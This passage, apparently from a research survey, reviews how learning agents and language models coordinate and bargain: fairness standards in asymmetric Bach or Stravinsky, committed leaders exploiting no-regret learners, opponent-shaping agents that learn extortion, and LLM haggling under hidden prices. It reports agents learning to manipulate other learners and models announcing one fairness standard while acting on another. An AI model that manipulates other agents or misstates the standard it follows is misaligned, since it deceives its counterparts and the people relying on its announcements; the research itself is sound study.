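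More capable models weren't consistently better at this game. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the lamp on whichever animal it saw. The models did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but now did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched the lamp on for both animals.

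None of these studies trained language models on different standards of fairness and then paired them, so the most direct evidence on normative disagreement still comes from the 2021 work with much simpler agents. The newer results suggest that language models can fail to coordinate even without it, and that when they do coordinate in a bargaining game, the split may have little to do with fairness.

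Hayler and colleagues found that the models consistently chose the safe option in the lamp game once both had the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. Owners have good reason to share such principles when their agents want the same thing. In an asymmetric bargaining problem, principles precise enough to select an outcome would also determine who gets more, so the owners would first have to bargain over the principles.

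## Agents that accept more than one standard of fairness

Owners who can't agree on one standard of fairness could build agents that accept several. Stastny and colleagues tried this in a March 2021 note, where the agents tell each other before play which standards they accept. In their November paper, the agents can't talk and must adapt during play.

### Announcing acceptable standards

In the note, Stastny and colleagues apply the following protocol to repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky:

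1. Each owner trains a separate tit-for-tat policy for every standard its agent is willing to follow.
2. The agents announce their lists of standards.
3. If the lists overlap, a random draw selects one of the shared standards, and both agents play the policy trained on it.
4. If the lists don't overlap, each agent falls back on the standard that favours it, which is utilitarian for player 1 and inequity-averse for player 2.

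The table gives the average payoffs per round.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts only utilitarian | Player 2 accepts only inequity-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only utilitarian | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Only inequity-averse | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Both | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

Two agents that accept both standards do well, but each could do better by insisting on its favourite standard. Player 1 gets 4 by insisting when player 2 is flexible, compared with 3 when both are flexible. Player 2 gets 2 instead of 1.5 by insisting when player 1 is flexible. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both agents to be flexible, and they get nothing if both insist.

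The note doesn't calculate how often talks would fail, but the rate can be worked out from the table. If player 1 insists, it gains 1 when player 2 is flexible and loses 2 when player 2 insists, so insisting is better only if player 2 insists less than a third of the time. Player 2 would gain 0.5 or lose 1, which gives the same threshold. In the mixed equilibrium, each side insists with probability 1/3 and otherwise accepts both standards. Talks then fail one time in nine, and the average payoffs are 8/3 and 4/3, a ninth less than two flexible agents would get. There are also equilibria in which one side always insists and the other is always flexible, but the agents then need some way to know which side insists.

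The announcements still help a good deal. Without them, players in the mixed equilibrium of a single round fail to coordinate five times in nine and earn only 4/3 and 2/3 on average.

In a pure coordination game, an agent loses nothing by accepting both choices. It always gets 1, while an agent that accepts only one gets 0 if its partner insists on the other.

Stastny and colleagues point out two further weaknesses of the protocol. A random draw between two efficient outcomes can be inefficient. Suppose there were a third concert worth 3.2 to player 1 and 1.7 to player 2. It would not be the best choice under either the utilitarian or the egalitarian standard, but both players would prefer it to a coin toss worth 3 and 1.5 on average. The players would also disagree about the odds and have to bargain over them, because player 1 would want the draw to favour the utilitarian standard.

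### Switching standards during play

In the November paper, a policy is norm-adaptive if it can follow different standards depending on what has happened so far. Stastny and colleagues built such a policy by extending their tit-for-tat agent. The agent starts with one standard from a list. If it detects that its partner is merely following a different standard, it draws again from the list, and it punishes the partner only for real defection.

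After a mismatch, two flexible agents have to redraw their standards at random. If each switched to the other's standard, their standards would still differ. If both instead draw evenly from two standards and notice a mismatch after one round, their draws match half the time, so they lose one round on average before they settle.

In the Bach or Stravinsky experiments, coordination failed only when the agents accepted no standard in common. Accepting more than one standard also helped the worse of the two mismatched pairs in the Coin Game, which had scored 0.12 out of 1. Its score rose to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent accepted both standards, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent did. The other pair had already scored 0.92, and its score fell to 0.85 when its inequity-averse agent accepted both standards.

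The paper says that replacing a single-standard agent with a flexible one leaves neither player worse off. This is plausible when the partner insists on one standard, but not when the partner is flexible too. In the announcement table, player 1's payoff drops from 4 to 3 if it stops insisting on one standard against a flexible partner.

The designers also have to write the list of standards in advance. If a partner follows a fair standard that isn't on the list, the agent may still mistake this for defection. A selfish partner can avoid punishment by following whichever listed standard benefits it most.

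### Why flexible agents are exploitable

Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability is unavoidable. If player 2 goes along with whichever concert player 1 insists on, the pair always cooperates, but player 1 has no reason to accept S, so player 2's policy cannot sustain the egalitarian outcome. To sustain it, player 2 would have to refuse B, and then both get nothing if player 1 insists on B. Better communication would not remove the problem, because player 1's incentive to insist comes from player 2's willingness to give way.

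"Exploitable" has a fairly mild meaning here. If the list contains only the utilitarian and egalitarian standards, no partner can use player 1's flexibility to push its payoff below 2, or player 2's to push its payoff below 1. An agent that accepted any efficient deal would have no such protection.

### Favouring one standard without insisting on it

An owner could also have its agent accept several standards but draw its favourite more often. Suppose player 1 draws the utilitarian standard 90% of the time and player 2 draws evenly. Half of their draws match, but 90% of the matches are utilitarian, so once they have settled, player 1 averages 3.8 and player 2 averages 1.1. If player 2 also draws its own favourite 90% of the time, neither standard has an advantage, but only 18% of draws match and the pair loses four or five rounds on average before settling. Favouring one standard is therefore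 a milder form of insisting on it, with the same temptation and risk.

An agent can also make concessions that don't reward the other side for demanding them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, an agent considers payoffs of (12, 12) fair, its partner considers (11, 13) fair, and each gets 8 if they don't cooperate. If the agent accepted (11, 13), other agents would have a reason to claim the same view of fairness as the partner. But it can safely accept (10, 11), because the partner then gets less than the 12 it would get under the agent's own standard.

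In Bach or Stravinsky, a utilitarian player 1 following this rule would concede only if player 2 got less than 1, and an egalitarian player 2 only if player 1 got less than 2. The best they could do is just below (2, 1), which they could approach by spending a third of the rounds at each concert and a third apart. This is much better than permanent deadlock, but it wastes at least a third of the surplus, even when both players are sincere. Yudkowsky also assumes that each agent already has a definition of a fair outcome. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

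DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, also reach the point (2, 1), but by studying programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' original demands would lead to an inefficient outcome, and both programs propose the same improvement, they play the improvement instead. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each is always willing to renegotiate at least up to its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

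But a better fallback also makes insisting safer. Suppose failed talks in the announcement game led to (2, 1) instead of (0, 0). Player 1 would then get 2 against an insistent partner whether it insisted or not, and would still gain by insisting against a flexible one. Player 2 would have the same incentive to insist. If both insisted, they would get 2 and 1, less than the 8/3 and 4/3 they average in the original mixed equilibrium. The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues compares a program with a renegotiating version of itself, so it does not rule out that owners would demand more once failure became less harmful.

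### Agreeing on a standard or a procedure beforehand

The developers could avoid these problems by choosing one standard together before training, though they would still have to bargain over which one. Stastny and colleagues think coordinating in this way may be easy in toy games but is likely to be intractable in complex ones, where the developers would also have to agree on one of the many policies that satisfy the standard. They call for methods that achieve most of the benefit of coordination with limited communication.

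Perhaps the agents could instead agree on a procedure for choosing between standards. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986), each player names a standard and demands the payoff it recommends. The procedure then removes every outcome that gives either player more than they demanded, and the players apply their standards to what remains. The Nash standard is the only one that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. However, this result covers only standards that don't depend on the scale of the payoffs, so it excludes the utilitarian and egalitarian standards. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that the procedure can produce an inefficient outcome when the players apply different standards.

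Other procedures favour other standards. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a related mechanism so that only the egalitarian standard is always an equilibrium. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, describe a mechanism that leads to the Nash solution if players cannot revise their claims and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. A developer who knows which standard benefits its agent can therefore argue for the procedure that leads to it.

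Stastny and colleagues suggest that a dynamic protocol, with offers and counter-offers as in Rubinstein's model, might leave fewer equilibria. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, have since designed one with a single predicted compromise in many settings. One side offers a set of outcomes. The other side either picks an outcome from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first side must pick.

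In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, let the outcome be the share of rounds that the players spend at B. Suppose player 1 offers every share from 70% to 100%, a range of 30 points. Player 2 could accept 70% but does better by replying with 0% to 30%, from which player 1 would pick 30%. Player 1 can avoid this only by offering a wider range. If player 1 offers 50% to 100%, player 2 gains nothing by replying, so they settle on 50%, where player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1.5.

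Neither agent has to state a standard of fairness, and whoever enforces the rules doesn't need to know the agents' preferences. But both agents must accept the enforcer and agree on how to measure the size of a set. If the measure gave shares above 80% as much weight as all other shares combined, the same protocol would lead to 80% at B, worth 3.6 to one agent and 1.2 to the other. The result also depends on both agents reasoning ahead, which the simple learners in earlier sections don't do.

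### Reasoning about principles together

Stastny and colleagues hoped that future agents could deliberate about which principles to use, and language models can at least hold such a discussion. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment in which groups of students had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before they knew their own income class. Of the 33 groups of AI agents, 29 chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, and three failed to agree. Of the 34 student groups, 23 chose that principle and seven failed to agree.

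The agreement depended on the models and the language used. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income instead, compared with four of 33 with US models. When the researchers described the agents' personas in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four of 34 in English. Developers who use different models or languages could therefore unintentionally create agents that favour different principles.

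This was also an easier problem than bargaining, because no agent knew which principle would benefit it, whereas each player in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky knows which standard gives it more. Language models have had mixed success even in simpler versions of the game. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option and never learned to take turns. Its coordination improved when researchers prompted it to reason about the other player, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated games, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

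Letting the models talk does not reliably help either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages consistently improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to worsen it in Bach or Stravinsky, although the researchers ran fewer trials of that game.

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language models with different starting priorities negotiate for three rounds over how to divide scarce hospital resources, such as intensive care beds, among eight patients. One model received documents describing an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. The other received either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. The model with the framework moderated its biased partner's proposals but did not fully persuade it. The final joint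 allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither model would have met alone.

However, the models with a framework did not consistently follow it. This is a problem for any protocol based on announced standards, because an agent may announce one standard and act on another, even if its owner is honest. A dishonest owner could have the agent announce whichever standard benefits the owner most. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists preventing such false claims as an open problem for AI negotiation.

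## A committed player against an opponent that learns

An agent that accepts several standards of fairness can lose out to a partner that insists on one. An agent that learns from its payoffs has a similar weakness, even if its designer never thought about fairness, because it adapts to whatever the other side keeps doing. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002) examines how another agent could exploit this weakness. Its motivating example is US government auctions of radio spectrum, where bidders may not legally negotiate but some have used their bids to threaten retaliation.

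### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone call a player a follower if it learns its best reply, and a leader if it chooses its behaviour by working out how a follower will adapt. Their simplest leader, Bully, finds the follower's best reply to each of Bully's actions, picks the action that then gives Bully the highest payoff, and repeats it forever. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the payoffs are (4, 1) if both players choose concert B and (2, 2) if both choose concert S, Bully always chooses B as player 1 and S as player 2.

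Their other leader, Godfather, looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Godfather plays its half of the pair for as long as the follower plays the other half. If the follower deviates, Godfather punishes it by holding it to its security level until it resumes its half. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky the security levels are 4/3 and 2/3, so both concerts qualify, and Godfather's designer would still have to choose between them.

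Littman and Stone tested both leaders against Q-learners that remembered their own last action. In all their games, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and the other player gets 1.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, those payoffs are 5 and 0. In the assurance game, they are 2 and 0, so each player does best to match the other. The table shows the average payoff of the player facing the Q-learner over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds.

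| Player facing the Q-learner | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Q-learner | 2.87 | 1.20 | 1.66 |
| Bully | 3.37 | 1.20 | 2.85 |
| Godfather | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.81 |

Bully did best in Chicken, where it never swerved and the learner gave way. In the assurance game, its commitment helped both players, because Bully always cooperated and the learner did best by cooperating too. Commitment is therefore not inherently exploitative. Godfather was the only one of the three to get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its threat works only if the learner can connect the punishment with its own earlier action. Against a Q-learner with no memory, Godfather averaged only 1.38.

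### Why a no-regret learner gives way

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved a general result about committed players that doesn't depend on Q-learning. They use three properties of learners:

- **Regret** is the total that the best single action would have earned against the other side's actual moves, minus what the learner earned. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero.
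- **Swap regret** is a stricter measure. It asks how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each of its actions with another one wherever it played that action, for instance B with S in every round where it chose B.
- **Mean-based** learners rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well behind that of another. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its past total rises.

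The benchmark for the leader is the Stackelberg value, the most it can get by committing first to a strategy to which the other side then gives its best reply. The strategy may be a random mix of actions. Deng and colleagues show that a leader who knows the learner's payoffs can get within any chosen margin of this value per round, if the game is long enough. The proof is short:

1. The leader starts from the mix that gives it the Stackelberg value. The learner may be indifferent between the reply the leader wants and some other reply.
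2. The leader adjusts the mix slightly, so that the reply it wants is strictly better for the learner than any other, by at least some margin m. This costs the leader a little in each round.
3. The leader plays the adjusted mix in every round. Each time the learner makes a different reply, its expected regret rises by at least m, so a learner with total regret R does this at most R/m times.
4. Since R grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner makes the wanted reply in nearly all of them.

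The second step requires that the learner have no weakly dominated action, meaning one that another action or mix of actions always matches or beats. The leader might be unable to make the learner strictly prefer such an action.

### Who commits gets the better deal

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a player who always chooses their favourite concert against a learner with low regret gets it in almost every round. Suppose the learner's total regret is at most 200 after 10,000 rounds. If player 1 always chooses B, player 2 earns 1 when she chooses B and nothing when she chooses S. Each choice of S adds 1 to her regret, so she makes at most 200 of them, and player 1 averages at least 3.92 per round. If player 2 always chooses S instead, each choice of B adds 2 to player 1's regret, so he makes at most 100 of them, and player 2 averages at least 1.98.

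The ultimatum game needs a separate argument because the assumption about dominated actions fails there. A responder who will take $1 does at least as well against every offer as one who holds out for $2. If the proposer offers $1 out of $10 every time, accepting earns the responder $1 and refusing earns nothing. A responder with regret of at most $200 therefore refuses at most 200 times in 10,000 rounds, and the proposer averages at least $8.82 per round.

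If the responder instead commits to refusing anything below $9, the proposer keeps $1 by offering exactly $9 and gets nothing by offering less or by giving everything away. By the same calculation, the responder averages at least $8.82. This threat wouldn't be credible in a single game, but against a learner it works without being believed, as long as the responder keeps refusing lower offers.

A greedier offer is less certain to be accepted. If the proposer offers 10 cents, each refusal adds only 10 cents of regret, so the responder could refuse 2,000 times, which lowers the proposer's guaranteed average to $7.92. An offer of x dollars guarantees an average of (10 − x)(1 − 0.02/x) dollars, which is largest, at $9.13, when the offer is about 45 cents. In a longer game, the learner's regret per round is lower, so the proposer can safely offer less.

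A no-regret learner's average payoff cannot fall below its security level in the long run, because the best single action in hindsight always earns at least that much. This protection is weak in bargaining. Player 2's security level is 2/3, which is less than the payoff of about 1 she gets when player 1 commits to B.

### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues found three cases in which the leader can get essentially no more than the Stackelberg value. The first is a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Bargaining games are not constant-sum, since a failed deal leaves both sides with less to share. The second is a learner with no swap regret. In the rounds where such a learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best reply to the leader's average behaviour in those rounds, so the leader can't average more than the Stackelberg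 value there. The third is a learner with only two actions, because the ordinary no-regret guarantee then limits swap regret too.

With three actions, a mean-based learner can be worse off. In the example below, the leader chooses a row and the learner chooses a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's. Deng and colleagues let the 0.1 shrink as the game gets longer.

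| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0.1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, −1) | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and if the leader plays Bottom less often than that, it no longer gains when the learner plays Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

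Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds, which brings the totals to 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Then it switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 per round and drops below Right after 50 rounds. Middle gains 1 per round but takes all 500 remaining rounds to catch up with Right. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the leader earns 2 in each of them, or about 0.9 per round over the whole game.

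The learner ends with a total of about zero, and it would not have earned more by playing any single action in every round, so it has almost no regret. But playing Middle in the rounds where it played Right would have earned it 450 more. A learner that kept its swap regret low would have switched to Middle in those rounds.

But low swap regret wouldn't help player 2 in Bach or Stravinsky. It stops a leader from getting more than the Stackelberg value, but player 1's Stackelberg value is already 4, the highest payoff in the game. Any no-regret algorithm leaves player 2 with about 1 once player 1 commits to B. To get more, she has to be willing to have regret, by refusing to play B even when it is her best response.

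Designers can still choose a learning algorithm with the opponent's reaction in mind. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) study a designer who commits to an algorithm, after which the opponent plays its most profitable response. The designer doesn't know the opponent's payoffs, only how likely each possible set of payoffs is. The paper gives an efficient way to construct the best no-regret algorithm for this situation. In effect, this algorithm offers each type of opponent a pattern of joint play and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent deviates, much as Godfather switches to punishment.

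### Hidden payoffs, several learners and hard calculations

These results assume that the leader knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that without this knowledge, no method can guarantee the leader its Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret learner can keep the leader's payoff a fixed amount per round below that value in at least one of two possible games.

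A repeated house sale shows how this can happen. Suppose a buyer values each house at $20,000 and knows that the seller's reservation price is either $14,000 or $17,000. The buyer offers slightly over $14,000, and the seller refuses. If the reservation price is $17,000, the buyer should soon offer more. But a seller with a reservation price of $14,000 could refuse just as many times and still have no regret in the long run, provided the low offers make up a vanishing share of all rounds. A buyer who gives up early overpays the $14,000 seller, but continuing to test means losing too many deals if the reservation price is $17,000.

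Knowing more about the learning rule can solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues show that the leader can first estimate the learner's payoffs and then commit, with a safety margin for errors, if the estimation takes up a vanishing share of the game. They prove that this is possible against a learner with two actions whose every update raises its payoff, and against one that uses a particular gradient method with known settings.

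Facing several learners also weakens the leader. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners want to match each other and the leader has only one action, so it can't influence them. The leader gets 1 if they match one way and 0 if they match the other. The learners can settle on the outcome worth 0 without any regret, although the Stackelberg value, with ties resolved in the leader's favour, is 1. D'Andrea recovers a weaker guarantee by assuming that the learners may coordinate in the way worst for the leader.

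The best manipulation is also hard to compute. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a near-optimal sequence of actions against multiplicative weights. Any efficient algorithm can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount per round. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a repeated game, so a good plan for manipulating the learner would give a good route. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to a broad class of mean-based learners and shows that letting the leader mix its actions doesn't help. In zero-sum games, by contrast, always playing the best reply to the learner's current behaviour falls short of the best plan by at most the learner's regret.

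These results offer little protection in simple bargaining. They apply to games where the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and they leave open whether a leader can do well with a suboptimal plan. In Bach or Stravinsky, a leader can choose B every time without calculating anything.

### Learning to manipulate a learner

So far, a person who understood the game has designed the leader's strategy, but researchers in opponent shaping study whether an agent can learn such strategies through its own training. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) introduces M-FOS, an agent that, unlike LOLA, can plan many updates ahead and doesn't need to know the other player's learning rule. M-FOS treats each complete repeated game as one move in a longer game. It looks at both players' current policies and chooses its own policy for the next game. The opponent then updates,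 and the process repeats 100 times. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains M-FOS to maximise its total payoff over all 100 games, so it can learn to accept a lower payoff early if this changes the opponent's later behaviour.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. LOLA averaged −1.30 against the same kind of learner, which averaged −1.52. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defecting and a policy that resembled extortion.

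William Press and Freeman Dyson described a strategy called extortion in 2012. The extorter defects on a cooperative partner just often enough to keep its own gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the partner's, but the partner still does best by cooperating. To test for extortion, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that saw each new policy and calculated its best reply. M-FOS averaged −0.71, and the two players' payoffs were close to the straight line that extortion produces.

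An opponent that always cooperated averaged about −1.58. Compared with mutual defection, M-FOS then gained 1.29 and its opponent gained 0.42, which was about a quarter of their joint gain. M-FOS had in effect learned to make a low ultimatum offer to an opponent that would accept it.

The result against the naive learner is more extreme and partly reflects poor learning. Always defecting would have guaranteed that learner at least −2 per round, so its regret was at least 0.14 per round. Lu and colleagues note that M-FOS exploits the gap between the learner's gradual updates and a true best reply. They also report that M-FOS exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only with one of their two methods of training M-FOS. With the other, the scores were −1.03 and −1.02.

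A similar caution applies to matching pennies, a zero-sum game. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), a shaper called SHAPER won 0.9 per round from a learner, while a shaper that remembered only the previous move won almost nothing. The game's Stackelberg value is 0, so no leader could keep winning like this against a no-regret learner.

Language models can learn to shape each other too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. The naive learner updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after 100 rounds and had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

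| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Of these games, Chicken is the closest to a bargaining problem. When two naive learners played, chance decided which of them always swerved, so each averaged 2. The shaper stopped swerving early in training and got the better role in every run. The combined payoff hardly changed, so the shaper gained at the other model's expense. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together but hunting hare is safer, the shaper led its partner to an outcome that was better for both.

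The Prisoner's Dilemma result is harder to explain as bargaining, because the naive model could have got at least 1 per round by always defecting. It probably didn't switch to defecting because it had almost stopped trying that move by the time the shaper began exploiting it, and so couldn't discover that defecting would give it a higher payoff. Real negotiating agents may explore more than this one did. The model was also small and could only answer with a single token, so the experiment doesn't show how well a larger model could use arguments or promises to steer a learner.

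Shaping can require a leader that keeps changing its behaviour. Lee and colleagues found that a naive learner facing DUOS, their agent with a learned update rule, ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When they replayed the games with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, so the changes in DUOS's policy over time had drawn the learner into cooperating. DUOS did this without seeing the learner's policy or payoffs. Its success against this particular learner is consistent with the impossibility result, which rules out only a guarantee against all no-regret learners.

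### When both sides try it

Two Bullies in Chicken both drive straight and get a payoff of 1 each. Littman and Stone describe the contest between them as a second game of Chicken, in which each side puts off learning for as long as it can. They add that an agent could gain by seeming too limited to respond to threats.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, choosing between committing and adapting is much like choosing which standards of fairness to announce. If two adaptable players are equally likely to settle on either concert, the payoffs are the same as in the announcement game, so the players again deadlock one time in nine in the mixed equilibrium.

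Shaping algorithms can do much worse than that. Lu and colleagues used a version of Chicken in which each driver scores −100 for a crash and between −1 and 1 for any other outcome. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, so they crashed in roughly 86% of rounds. After a single update, LOLA usually settled on driving straight, which works against an opponent that will yield.

When LOLA played M-FOS, the outcome depended on which committed first, as in Schelling's house sale. M-FOS had to start from a random policy, and by the time it could respond, LOLA was already driving straight. M-FOS gave way and averaged −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When the researchers also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

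Yet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual manipulation can lead to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents built on sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models. Training against many random opponents taught an agent to identify its opponent and adapt within a single 100-round game. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to extort it. But when the researchers trained two extorters against each other, both became more cooperative.

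Agents that trained from the start with a mixture of random opponents and other learners also ended up cooperating. They defected if they trained only with another learner or were told whom they were facing. In both cases they didn't need to work out how an opponent behaves, so they didn't learn to adapt in ways that other agents could use to influence them.

The difference between the games probably comes from what each manipulator wants the other to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each pushes the other to cooperate, and both can succeed. In Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky, each pushes the other to give way. If neither does, they crash in Chicken or go to different concerts in Bach or Stravinsky.

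Training agents with copies of themselves can prevent some of these failures. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. The resulting pairs cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and almost always avoided crashing in Chicken. A version of DUOS that trained only with copies of itself also learned to swerve. But Chicken has an obvious fair outcome, in which both drivers swerve, while asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has none. The LOLA agents that Stastny and colleagues paired from separate training runs did badly in that game.

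## Language models haggling when one or both sides hide their price

A leader that doesn't know the payoffs of a learner selling a house can't tell whether the learner needs $17,000 or is only holding out for it. In ordinary haggling, both sides have this problem, and every offer reveals information. A buyer who bids $16,000 reveals that the house is worth at least that much to him, which gives the seller a reason to ask for more. If he bids $15,000, he reveals less, but he is more likely to lose the house. Economists say a buyer is shading when he bids below his reservation price, and a seller is shading when she asks for more than hers.

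In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far rational players should shade their offers from their true values in a simple game. A buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to themselves. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer submits a bid and the seller submits an ask at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between. Otherwise they don't trade, and neither gains anything.

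The game has many equilibria. In the best-known one, both sides follow a linear rule:

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12 and ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

To check the buyer's rule, suppose the seller follows hers. Her asks then spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12, so a bid of b in that range succeeds with probability 1.5(b − 1/4). The average price when it succeeds is 3b/4 + 1/16. The buyer's expected gain is therefore

1.5(b − 1/4)(v − 3b/4 − 1/16),

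which is largest at b = 2v/3 + 1/12. If the item is worth 0.8 to him, an honest bid of 0.8 would succeed 82.5% of the time and earn 0.1375 per trade, or 0.113 on average. The rule tells him to bid about 0.62 instead. That bid succeeds only 55% of the time but earns 0.275 per trade, or 0.151 on average.

When both sides shade like this, the bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. As a result, 44% of the pairs who could gain from trading fail to trade. These pairs have the least to gain, so the players lose only about 16% of the possible surplus.

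### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Better rules cannot remove this problem entirely, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year. Suppose that the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, and that every value in each range can occur. Their theorem states that no procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

- The two sides trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer, and never when it is worth more to the seller.
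- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to subsidise the trade.
- Each side does best by reporting its true value if the other does the same.

The theorem also covers haggling, despite the last condition, because for any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure there is an equivalent procedure in which honesty is a best reply.

A procedure can meet the other conditions if an outsider subsidizes it. For example, the buyer could pay the cost the seller reports, while the seller receives the value the buyer reports. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and the outsider supplies the other 0.5.

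### Haggling with and without the other side's price

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models play a longer version of the bid-and-ask game. Buyer and seller each submit a price and a written message at the same time, for up to six rounds. They trade at the midpoint as soon as the bid reaches the ask, and if it never does, both get nothing. Each agent also reads in its prompt that it can always trade on the open market at its reservation price.

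The researchers used ten cheap goods and drew new reservation prices for every trial. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's reservation price was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. The researchers told each agent its own price. Depending on the condition, they also told the other side's price to both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An agent that wasn't told the other's price was still told the range it came from.

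Economic models of one-sided information usually predict that the informed side gets most of the surplus. If a seller knows the buyer will pay up to $2.80, she can ask for $2.75 and refuse to go lower. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use this prediction only as a rough guide, because the rules of their game differ somewhat from those in the models.

Each of five models played against a copy of itself in 80 trials per condition. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, with failed deals counted as zero.

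| Model | Both know both prices | Only the seller does | Only the buyer does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

With every model, the uninformed side got the larger share, whether it was buying or selling. At least 97.5% of negotiations in each condition ended in a deal.

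### Why ignorance paid

The offers explain much of this. The next table gives the share of the surplus each side would have received if the other side had accepted its first or last offer, averaged over the five models. The other side could accept an offer above 100% only at a loss.

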